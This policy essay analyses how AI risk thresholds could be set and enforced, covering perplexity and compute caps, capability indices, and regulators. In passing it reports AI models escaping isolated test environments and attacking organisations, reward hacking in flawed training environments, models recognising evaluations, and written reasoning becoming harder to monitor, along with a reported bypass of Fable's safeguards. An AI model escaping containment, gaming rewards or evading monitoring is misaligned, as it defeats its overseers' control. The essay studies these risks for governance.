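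Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all take competitors' models into account in some of their decisions. For a single release, it makes sense to consider only the risk a model adds, known as its marginal risk. If an equally dangerous model is already available, withholding the new one may give up its benefits without making anyone much safer.

The problem appears when every developer uses this measure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic is 0.3 per cent without AI. One developer releases a model with weak safeguards, which raises the chance to 0.8 per cent. Another then releases an equally capable model with equally weak safeguards, which raises the chance only to 0.85 per cent because most attackers could already use the first model.

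The newcomer can truthfully say that its model adds 0.05 percentage points. The original developer can now say the same, because if it withdrew its model, attackers could switch to the newcomer's. Together the companies report 0.1 points of marginal risk, less than a fifth of the 0.55 points that AI has added.

The accepted level can also rise with each release. Suppose each new model may increase the existing risk by up to 10 per cent. After ten increases of 10 per cent, the risk is 2.6 times its original level. If twelve companies each release two models in a year, the risk could be almost ten times its original level by the end of the year, even though every release met the rule. If the companies had to keep the total risk within 10 per cent of the original level, the number of releases wouldn't matter. Real models probably won't all add the maximum, since many give attackers nothing they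 don't already have, but the rule would not prevent the increase.

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy includes some protection against this. Anthropic must acknowledge in its Risk Reports when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other developers' models. If the industry's total risk is high and Anthropic uses marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and describe its efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this argument is a major factor in the decision, the board and the trust that helps oversee the company must both approve the report.

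These rules make the reasoning visible, but they don't limit the total risk. Anthropic could report that this risk is unacceptably high but that it will continue because its own contribution is small, and each of its competitors could truthfully report the same.

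## Could all developers share one measured limit?

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause mainly because it feared that a company pausing alone would fall behind less careful ones. A limit that every developer observed would remove that fear. Outsiders could also check a measured limit more easily than a company's judgment that its risks are acceptable. The main candidates are the computation used to train a model, how well the model predicts text, and its combined score on many tests.

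### Training compute

Laws in California and the EU already use training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, to decide which models to regulate. A limit on training compute could also apply to every developer. Training compute rises with a model's size and the amount of data it learns from, and increasing both has generally produced more capable models.

Better algorithms weaken this link. In an invented example, a dangerous ability takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train today, and better algorithms cut the requirement to a third each year. A ceiling of 10^26 would block the ability this year but not next year, when it would take about 7 × 10^25. The real rate may be faster. Commenters on *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* discussed estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 16- to 26-fold a year, although such estimates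 may overstate what better algorithms contribute.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Those models would fall below California's threshold. A commenter in the thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) pointed out that "most" does not mean "all", so the strongest models may have used more.

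Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the legal threshold to 10^25. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently. That makes the recommendation more credible. However, if the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, a tenfold cut offsets only about two years of progress.

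The disclosure also worried backslashN, who started the thread, because many proposals for international agreements rely on monitoring large computing clusters. With 10,000 chips, a tenth of the number in the earlier example, a run of 10^26 operations would take less than ten months. Inspectors would have to find many more clusters of that size.

Compute is also a poor guide to how much ability a model gains after *pretraining*, the first stage, in which it learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning to teach it to solve problems, write code and follow instructions. A legal threshold can include the operations from both stages, but an operation in one stage may add much more ability than one in the other.

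A model can also use extra computation each time it answers a question. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws largely assumed more advanced AI would come from bigger pretraining runs, while companies were turning to reasoning at the time of use. Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of finding a software flaw on each attempt. With 100 independent attempts and a way to check the results, its chance rises to more than 99 per cent with no extra training compute.

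The best argument for using compute is that a developer knows roughly how much a training run will need before starting it, and so before any finished model can be tested. This is why Koessler and colleagues and the Frontier Model Forum would use compute only as a filter to select models for closer scrutiny. A filter that wrongly selects a harmless model leads to some extra testing, whereas a ceiling would stop anyone from building it. A filter can therefore be set low enough to catch most dangerous models, at a level where a ceiling would probably block a lot of harmless work.

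### How perplexity works

*Perplexity* measures how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. The model reads the text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives a probability to every possible next token. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then:

perplexity = (1/(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

Suppose a model gives the four words of a sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8. Their product is 1/128, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 128, or about 3.4. This means the average uncertainty per word was the same as in a choice between about 3.4 equally likely words. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

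Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call *pretraining loss*. For the four words, the natural logarithm is about 1.2. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports that OpenAI's published figures are also logarithms and that the company measured them on its internal source code.

A model's perplexity depends on how its developer divides text into tokens. If another model splits the same sentence into eight tokens and also gives the whole sentence a probability of 1/128, its perplexity is the eighth root of 128, or about 1.8. That score looks much better, although the model predicted the sentence equally well. *Perplexity of a probability distribution*, a set of technical notes, therefore warns against comparing scores across vocabularies. Developers could fix this problem by averaging over characters instead of tokens.

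The choice of text is harder to standardize. OpenAI reports a loss of 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic reports 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, yet the two models score close together on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, at 176.4 and 179.4. A shared limit would need a shared test text that no developer had trained on. Somebody would have to keep the text secret and replace it occasionally, and each replacement could shift the scores.

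### OpenAI's proposals

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as a shared measure on 22 November. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) argues that most AI techniques harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a huge amount of data. On this view, the quality of the predictor is the best single sign of how far AI has advanced.

Models quickly reach the top of most benchmarks, but they can usually still improve a little on perplexity. Developers can also measure perplexity before reinforcement learning, the stage in which some dangerous behaviour may first appear. Pachocki linked a loss of about 0.91, which GPT-4 reached, to the start of productive step-by-step reasoning, and losses below 0.8 to "transformative capabilities in fields like cybersecurity and mathematics", as Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way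 to limit AI development*.

Pachocki wanted developers to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each developer would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. The essay did not name a limit or define "well enough".

OpenAI acknowledged using only a small amount of text for the measurements, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). The philosopher Toby Ord, who co-wrote *Probing the Improbable*, worried that the shape of OpenAI's curve might come from its measurement method. OpenAI tested its models on code, and newer models train more heavily on code, so they might improve faster on that text than in general.

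A more basic problem is that the links between loss and ability are known only in hindsight. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. If the next limit were 0.70, nobody could say what dangers it would prevent. A lower loss probably means a more capable model, so a developer could still use the limit to decide when to pause and examine a model. But the developer couldn't derive the limit from a maximum acceptable risk, as Koessler and colleagues want to do for capability thresholds.

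On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, turned the idea into a broader proposal. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports their two principles:

- The limits can rise as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow.
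- A developer must show that it has adequate safeguards before it passes each one.

Altman and Brockman called perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ", but they wanted the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Developers would thus use perplexity to decide when to stop, and evidence about monitoring to decide when they could continue. The second decision requires the kind of judgment that a measured limit was supposed to avoid, because two companies could agree on their models' perplexity and still disagree about whether either company can monitor its models.

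The proposal doesn't give the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or explain what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. Its reason for shared rules is that cautious developers would otherwise be left behind. In September, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models after an agent broke out of an isolated training environment. The company wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost", Constantin reports.

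Anthropic also slowed down alone. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on the same day as OpenAI's proposal that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. These delays show that the companies will give up some time without an agreement, but weeks are much easier to give up than the months or years that a hard safety problem might take to solve.

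### Anthropic's figures

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic on 4 December. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, welcomed OpenAI's disclosure and published Anthropic's own loss figures, which go back to 2023. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the numbers alongside scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index:

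| Anthropic model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

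Anthropic's best internal model in November was well ahead of anything it had released. Its internal model from August already had almost the same loss as Fable 5.2, its strongest public model in early December. A common limit that covered only public models would therefore miss the models developers use for their own research.

### What a cap on perplexity would miss

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that it ignores everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's older models show how much that can be:

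| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the same loss, but 3.7 Sonnet scored 10.5 points higher.

Anthropic's 2026 models fit Pachocki's idea better. In the table, the seven models from Fable 5 onwards rank in almost the same order by loss as by capability, with only the August model out of place. But a given drop in loss doesn't always correspond to the same gain in capability. METR found in November that OpenAI's loss had been falling roughly four to ten times faster since the start of 2026, while growth in its capability scores had sped up much less.

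Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much a cap might slow progress. He fitted an equation that predicts a model's capability score from its perplexity and release date, using 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall.

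On those figures, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. An advance of 20 points would take nearly three years instead of one and a half. Ivanov wasn't sure the result would hold for closed models, especially once a cap gave companies a reason to put all their effort into other methods. He also found that measuring perplexity on code, web pages or other text made little difference, which partly eases the worry about OpenAI's use of code.

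Halving the speed could still be worthwhile, since it would give safety researchers twice as long to prepare for each new level of ability. However, developers could also use the time to find better ways to train models, a problem that Lorica (2026) takes from Kaplan's reply in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. When the limit rose, they could apply several years of improvements at once, and the next models might show a large jump in ability.

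### How developers could game it

Another drawback is that a developer can easily make a model's perplexity look worse than it should. In the four-word example, if the developer adjusts the model to give the last word a probability of 1/128 instead of 1/8, the perplexity doubles from 3.4 to 6.7. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could be extremely capable.

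Kaplan describes subtler methods. A developer could change how quickly the model adjusts towards the end of pretraining, add other training goals, or leave the test text in an unfamiliar format. Each could raise the measured loss without weakening the model after reinforcement learning. This could happen without any intent to cheat, because a developer under a cap has no reason to remove anything that happens to make the loss look high.

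Customers don't buy a model for its pretraining loss, so a developer loses almost nothing by scoring badly on it. A low score on a capability index is harder to fake, because the developer has to either make the product worse or misreport the results, which an auditor is more likely to catch.

### Would a cap make AI less safe?

Kaplan also objects that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. They could start from smaller models and do much more reinforcement learning on them, or move some ordinary text prediction into that later stage, where the cap wouldn't count it. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, each with its own tasks and rewards. If a reward is flawed, intensive training can teach the model to exploit the flaw, and some of the company's recent alignment problems came from faulty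 environments.

Kaplan also reported an automated test of misaligned behaviour in four models that went through similar later training. The scores, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, which had the weakest pretrained base, to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, which had the strongest. This would fit the idea that stronger bases learn more from alignment training. But four models from one company are weak evidence, as Kaplan acknowledges. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which may partly explain its good behaviour.

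OpenAI, on the other hand, reasonably worries that models may become harder to monitor as they improve. Developers monitor models partly by reading their written reasoning. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, and it reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat harder to read. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked to.

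Perplexity may therefore be more useful as a warning about monitoring than as a measure of overall ability. If people will become unable to follow a model's reasoning as its loss falls, it makes sense to stop at certain levels of loss and check whether they still can. Kaplan replies that the monitoring models will improve too, and considers heavy reinforcement learning the greater risk. The published evidence doesn't settle which view is right. To find out, developers would need to compare a model with a strong base and light later training against an equally capable model with a weaker base and heavier later training.

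### Would a combined index do better?

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of the finished model, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. Because the index measures models after reinforcement learning, it would have ranked o3 above GPT-4.5. It can also compare models from different developers without access to their training data or knowledge of how they split text.

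The index is much less precise than its decimal places suggest. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a range from about 151.5 to 158.4. The best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, so the range for that one model spans more than five months of progress at the frontier. If the limit were 155, one developer could argue that the model was below it and another that it was above.

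The points are also hard to interpret. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an online essay, compares them to IQ points, whose spacing depends on the assumptions of the underlying model. A rise from 170 to 180 doesn't necessarily mean the same increase in ability or danger as a rise from 130 to 140. Two models with equal scores can also have different strengths. One might be much better at hacking and the other at biology, so a limit on the index couldn't replace separate thresholds for those abilities.

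Scores also depend on the test conditions. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the configurations available to the public. The 3-point gap between Fable 5.2 and Astra may partly reflect that difference. A shared limit would need rules on how long a model can think, which tools it can use and how many attempts it gets. It would also need new benchmarks whenever models reached the top of the old ones, and some way to compare scores between them.

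The biggest disadvantage of the index is that the final score comes late. A developer can measure loss before it starts reinforcement learning, but by the time it has a final capability score, the model exists and staff may already be using it. Testing at intervals during reinforcement learning would help. Kaplan also supports waiting some days after a new internal model finishes training before anyone uses it for research on making AI more capable. That would leave time for tests, though not for the longer laboratory studies that Anthropic found too slow.

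Even a perfect index would measure how capable a model is, not how safely its developer can use it. Kaplan therefore wants developers to test whether models can evade monitoring and to track how much AI speeds up AI research and how far people remain involved. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing the share of AI research that AI does, how well the company oversees its agents and how it allocates its computation. These measures relate more directly to the danger both companies want to avoid, AI improving itself without human control, but they are harder to compare between companies.

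The index seems a better basis for a limit than perplexity, mainly because a developer has to give something up to lower its score. Perplexity is better for deciding when to start checking. A rule could require a developer whose new base model reached an agreed loss to pause before reinforcement learning, plan the tests and show that its monitoring worked. The developer would then need a further review if the model's capability score passed an agreed level during training. As with Anthropic's threshold for automated research, the rule would also have to specify how sure the developer must be that it has reached the limit before it has to stop.

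## What makes a threshold hold?

Even a shared limit on AI development would need somebody to check compliance and act when a developer exceeded it. Nuclear regulators have done both for decades. We can compare their system with the one for AI by asking who sets the number, who checks the calculation, what happens when an operator exceeds the number, and how it may be changed.

### A British reactor

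Running a nuclear power station in Britain requires a licence from ONR, the nuclear regulator. Legislation sets the limits on radiation dose, and ONR sets the other figures in its inspectors' handbook. Operators can comment on these figures but don't set them.

The operator does the calculations and writes a safety case arguing that the plant is safe enough. ONR's inspectors then examine the case and can demand more evidence or withhold permission for the next stage of work.

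If a plant exceeds a figure, ONR can press for improvements or order a shutdown. ONR consults the public before revising its figures, so an operator can't loosen one after its plant exceeds it.

Most of ONR's figures are flexible, but they still constrain the operator because it has to persuade a regulator that doesn't profit from the plant. Independent oversight isn't always enough, however. The FAA had a numerical threshold and the power to ground the 737 MAX, but it left the aircraft flying after its own analysts forecast more crashes.

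The answers for AI are quite different:

| | ONR | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the number? | Legislators and ONR | The developer | The developer, following the Code's criteria |
| Who checks the calculation? | ONR's inspectors | The law requires no outside check | The AI Office, if it chooses to |
| What happens when a plant or model exceeds it? | Improvements or a shutdown | Whatever the developer's framework requires, with fines for ignoring it | The same, but the AI Office can also demand safeguards or a recall |
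| How may it be changed? | By legislation or after public consultation | The developer changes it and publishes its reasons | The developer changes it and informs the AI Office |

### California's first year

SB 53 makes a company's safety framework binding but leaves the content to the company. The company must update its framework at least once a year, and the framework must cover models that only employees use (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of changing the framework.

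OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that the model might have reached a Critical threshold. A company could loosen its framework on the day of such an announcement, release the model under the new rules 27 days later and still publish the change within thirty days. There is no sign that OpenAI did this, but the law doesn't clearly prevent it.

The penalties are also small. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which a company with yearly sales of $50 billion takes in about every ten minutes. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) notes that the law has no independent audits, no ban on deploying dangerous models and no dedicated regulator. California's politicians had rejected stronger provisions like these.

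*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment in November, gives a more favourable assessment, describing SB 53 as a way to gather evidence. Governments that act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 therefore leaves companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar approaches.

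So far the law relies more on trust than on verification. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call it a "critical first step", but they want California to build its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. A year after the law passed, they were still discussing which companies such rules should cover and how detailed a framework should be, and an inspector can hardly enforce a threshold if nobody has decided how precisely the company must state it.

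The report also shows how few people have the necessary expertise. One of its writers has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the California agency that receives incident reports, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. This doesn't discredit their work, but a regulator that wants independent experts will often have to hire from the companies it oversees, or will lose staff to them.

### The EU AI Office

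The EU has much stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand information, test a model itself, require safeguards and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026). For the company with $50 billion in sales, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion. The AI Office can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

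It plans to use these powers gradually. It prefers to start with a "technical compliance dialogue", in which staff discuss a company's practices with the company, and to use the formal powers when talking isn't enough. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the formal powers also escalate, starting with requests for information. A company can be fined just for giving incomplete or misleading answers.

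The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. They covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office, which has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

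The summer's security breaches are the first real test. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations. In October the Commission asked both companies for more detail, including whether the breaches had affected anyone in the EU. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

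Even if an investigation opens in December, it will come about five months after the first disclosure, and OpenAI released Astra in the meantime. The delay is partly because the AI Office had no enforcement powers until August, and a careful investigation takes time. But a regulator that needs months to establish what happened can't stop a release that is weeks away unless it uses its stronger powers early.

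The Act may not cover what happened, because it exempts research and both companies' models escaped during tests. Bloomberg's sources thought the breaches could still count as a failure to assess risk, but legal experts had questioned this in October. California's law is weaker, but it explicitly covers models used inside the company.

### What outside reviewers may see

Outside review of AI companies' risk reports mostly depends on the companies' permission. Anthropic let METR see the private version of its August report and decided what METR could publish. METR still criticised the report, so the review was more than a formality. But a reviewer with no right of access has a reason to be tactful, because the company can decline to invite it back.

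Nuclear regulators also withhold information from the public, such as how guards protect a reactor, but ONR's inspectors have seen the whole safety case and can shut the plant down. In Anthropic's case, METR had seen most of the redacted evidence but had no authority over the company. The public had no access to that evidence and no authority either.

SB 53 lets companies redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A company must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why, and must keep the original for five years. Investigators can use the original later, but it doesn't help anyone judge the threshold at the time. Under the EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, developers give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework.

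Separating a company's methods from its results would help when deciding what to redact. Anthropic's worry about helping competitors is a reason to hide how it sped up its research, but a much weaker reason to hide the estimated speed-up, which readers need to compare with the threshold. A reviewer could have the right to publish such estimates, and to say whether the redacted evidence supports them, without the company's approval.

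*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for rigorous third-party assessment of companies' safety and security practices. If such an assessment covered a threshold, the auditor would need to see the evidence before the company decides whether the model has crossed it. METR's view of Anthropic's July models came out too late to affect what the company did with them that summer.

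### A shutdown without a threshold

Unlike California, the US government acted quickly and forcefully in June 2026, without a published standard. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours.

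In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) thinks the government probably relied on export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology abroad. The Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter that immediately imposes a licence requirement, without public consultation. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model. These letters are not public, and Just Security called the breadth of this one unprecedented.

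It isn't clear that the law extends that far. A model's weights are fairly easy to treat as exportable technology, but ordinary users never receive them. They send questions to Anthropic's servers and get answers back. Export controls have not traditionally covered this kind of remote use, and in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill that would cover it.

The two sides also disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown how to bypass Fable's safeguards. He said this could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the tester had found only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

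A published threshold would at least have given experts something to test. Suppose the rule had been that a model must go offline if outsiders can use it to find serious, previously unknown flaws in well-defended systems. Experts could have checked whether the flaws were serious and new, and whether OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find them too. Without a rule, Anthropic couldn't show that it had complied, and the government didn't have to explain why it had no plans to restrict similar models.

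About two weeks later, Commerce let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. In a letter quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, the commerce secretary found that "appropriate safeguards are in place". Anthropic restored both models on 1 July.

The order also affected other developers. An executive order of 2 June had explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing and set up a voluntary scheme in which a developer could ask whether its model counted as a "covered frontier model" and give the government early access. Lawfare described the provision as "conspicuously hands-off". But on 26 June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and released it widely only after the government approved in July.

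The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that companies can hardly treat such requests as voluntary after seeing what happened to Anthropic. The Center is a progressive advocacy group and a strong critic of the president, but the sequence of events supports its argument. The administration reportedly finished the scheme's details in August and kept them secret. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), by the same writer, noted that it was still unclear which models the scheme covered and who was allowed to read it.

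The best defence of the government is that no list of thresholds can anticipate every danger, and a serious danger may need a response within hours. A regulator needs some emergency power of this kind. The Center for American Progress agrees, but wants any restriction to be temporary, disclosed and open to challenge in court. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models after an outside assessment, with protection against political favouritism.

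### Arguments instead of pass marks

A safety case can replace a fixed pass mark or work alongside one. Suppose a model fails the test because it knows enough biology to help someone make a weapon. The developer might still argue that releasing it is safe because its filters block nearly all dangerous requests, staff would quickly notice a new way round them, they could close the gap before anyone made much progress, and nobody could steal the weights. Each claim needs its own evidence, such as the results of experts' attempts to defeat the filters.

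This is more flexible than a pass mark. A developer can replace one safeguard with a better one, and the reviewer can judge the whole system instead of a single score. But the argument holds only if every necessary claim is true. If a reviewer is 95 per cent sure of each of the four claims, and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is only about 81 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure of the conclusion, the reviewer would have to be almost 99 per cent sure of each claim.

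Reviewing a safety case is therefore much harder than checking a measurement. A technician can compare the lead in a water sample with a number, but the reviewer has to understand the system well enough to notice what the argument leaves out. Boeing's argument about MCAS looked sound as long as nobody questioned its assumption about how quickly pilots would react. A reviewer of an AI safety case also needs access to the model, enough time to test it and the authority to reject the argument.

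Critics worry that developers will start from the conclusion they want. This happened with the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006, soon after the safety case was completed, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, probably because leaking fuel reached a hot pipe, and all 14 people aboard died. An official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying, so the work became a paperwork exercise that missed the danger.

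AI companies have similar incentives, and they are giving themselves more freedom to choose their evidence. Anterola and colleagues report that by April 2026 Anthropic's policy no longer specified in advance which test results would show that a model had crossed the chemical and biological thresholds. The company had good reason to distrust its old tests. But if it chooses the tests after seeing the model, it can give more weight to those with reassuring results, perhaps without noticing.

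A developer could reduce this problem by stating in advance which findings would defeat its argument, for example that an expert gets past the filters within 20 hours. It could also pay a second team to write the best case against release. Neither measure is as good as a reviewer who can refuse approval. British nuclear regulation combines argument with numerical figures. The operator argues its case freely but has to compare its calculated risks with ONR's figures. This makes it harder to hide a bad result in a long argument, and the operator still has to explain what the figures leave out.

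### A government scale of hazard levels

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy paper that circulated in November, proposes that the US government take over setting thresholds. It calls for a common scale of AI hazard levels, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards for each level. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would write the scale, test it against real incidents and publish it within six months.

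The paper's two models are the Department of Energy's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The Department assigns hazard categories largely by how much radioactive material a facility holds and how far an accident could spread harm. Anthropic had already borrowed the biosafety levels for its AI Safety Levels, but it could redefine its own levels.

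Federal examiners would work inside the companies, as they do at large banks and nuclear power plants. They would have full access to facilities and models, and would check safeguards during development. They would cover only national security, a limit meant to keep them out of business decisions and arguments about what models may say. For AI used in high-risk military and intelligence work, the paper also proposes independent testing before use, and penalties for companies that knowingly hide serious risks.

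This would answer the first two of the four questions much as ONR does. The third is less clear, because the paper doesn't specify whether examiners could stop a release if a model's safeguards were too weak for its level. Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors are effective partly because their agencies can impose restrictions. An AI examiner who could only write a report would have better access than METR but not much more power.

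The scale would also have the same measurement problem. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, and a laboratory usually knows which germ it is handling, but a model's hazard level would depend on abilities that its developer may not have found yet. OpenAI discovered this when its unreleased model broke into Hugging Face. Government levels would help by stopping each company from choosing its own definition of "dangerous", but the examiners would still have to decide how sure they need to be that a model belongs in a higher level.

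### Margins and revision dates

One response to poor measurement is to act well before the threshold. The size of the margin depends on how long the safeguards take to build and how fast models improve. If an ability doubles every D months and the safeguards take L months, the developer should start when the ability is at this fraction of the threshold:

1/2^(L/D)

For example, suppose a rule requires strong safeguards for models that can complete 100-hour tasks, and the safeguards take six months to build. METR found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would more than triple in six months, so the developer should start building the safeguards when its models can complete tasks of about 32 hours. If the measurement could be too low by a factor of 1.5, the developer should start at 21 hours. Like the buffer in Anthropic's original policy, this margin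 would stop working once the developer couldn't measure how close a model was to the threshold.

A threshold needs more frequent revision when the technology it covers changes faster. British nuclear operators review their safety cases thoroughly about every ten years, which suits a reactor that changes slowly. SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend updates to the law's main definitions every year from 2027. At METR's rate, time horizons grow about tenfold in a year, so even a yearly review could be badly out of date before the next one. They would roughly triple in the six months allowed for writing the federal hazard scale.

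With fixed revision dates, a company also can't choose to rewrite a threshold just as one of its models reaches it. Some changes can't wait, such as the monitoring rules OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face breach, but those rules made its safeguards stricter. A regulator could let companies tighten a threshold at any time but loosen it only at a scheduled review, with the looser version applying only to models whose training had not yet begun. This might produce the kind of ratchet the British nuclear review criticized, so the scheduled reviews would have to consider seriously whether any limits had become too strict.
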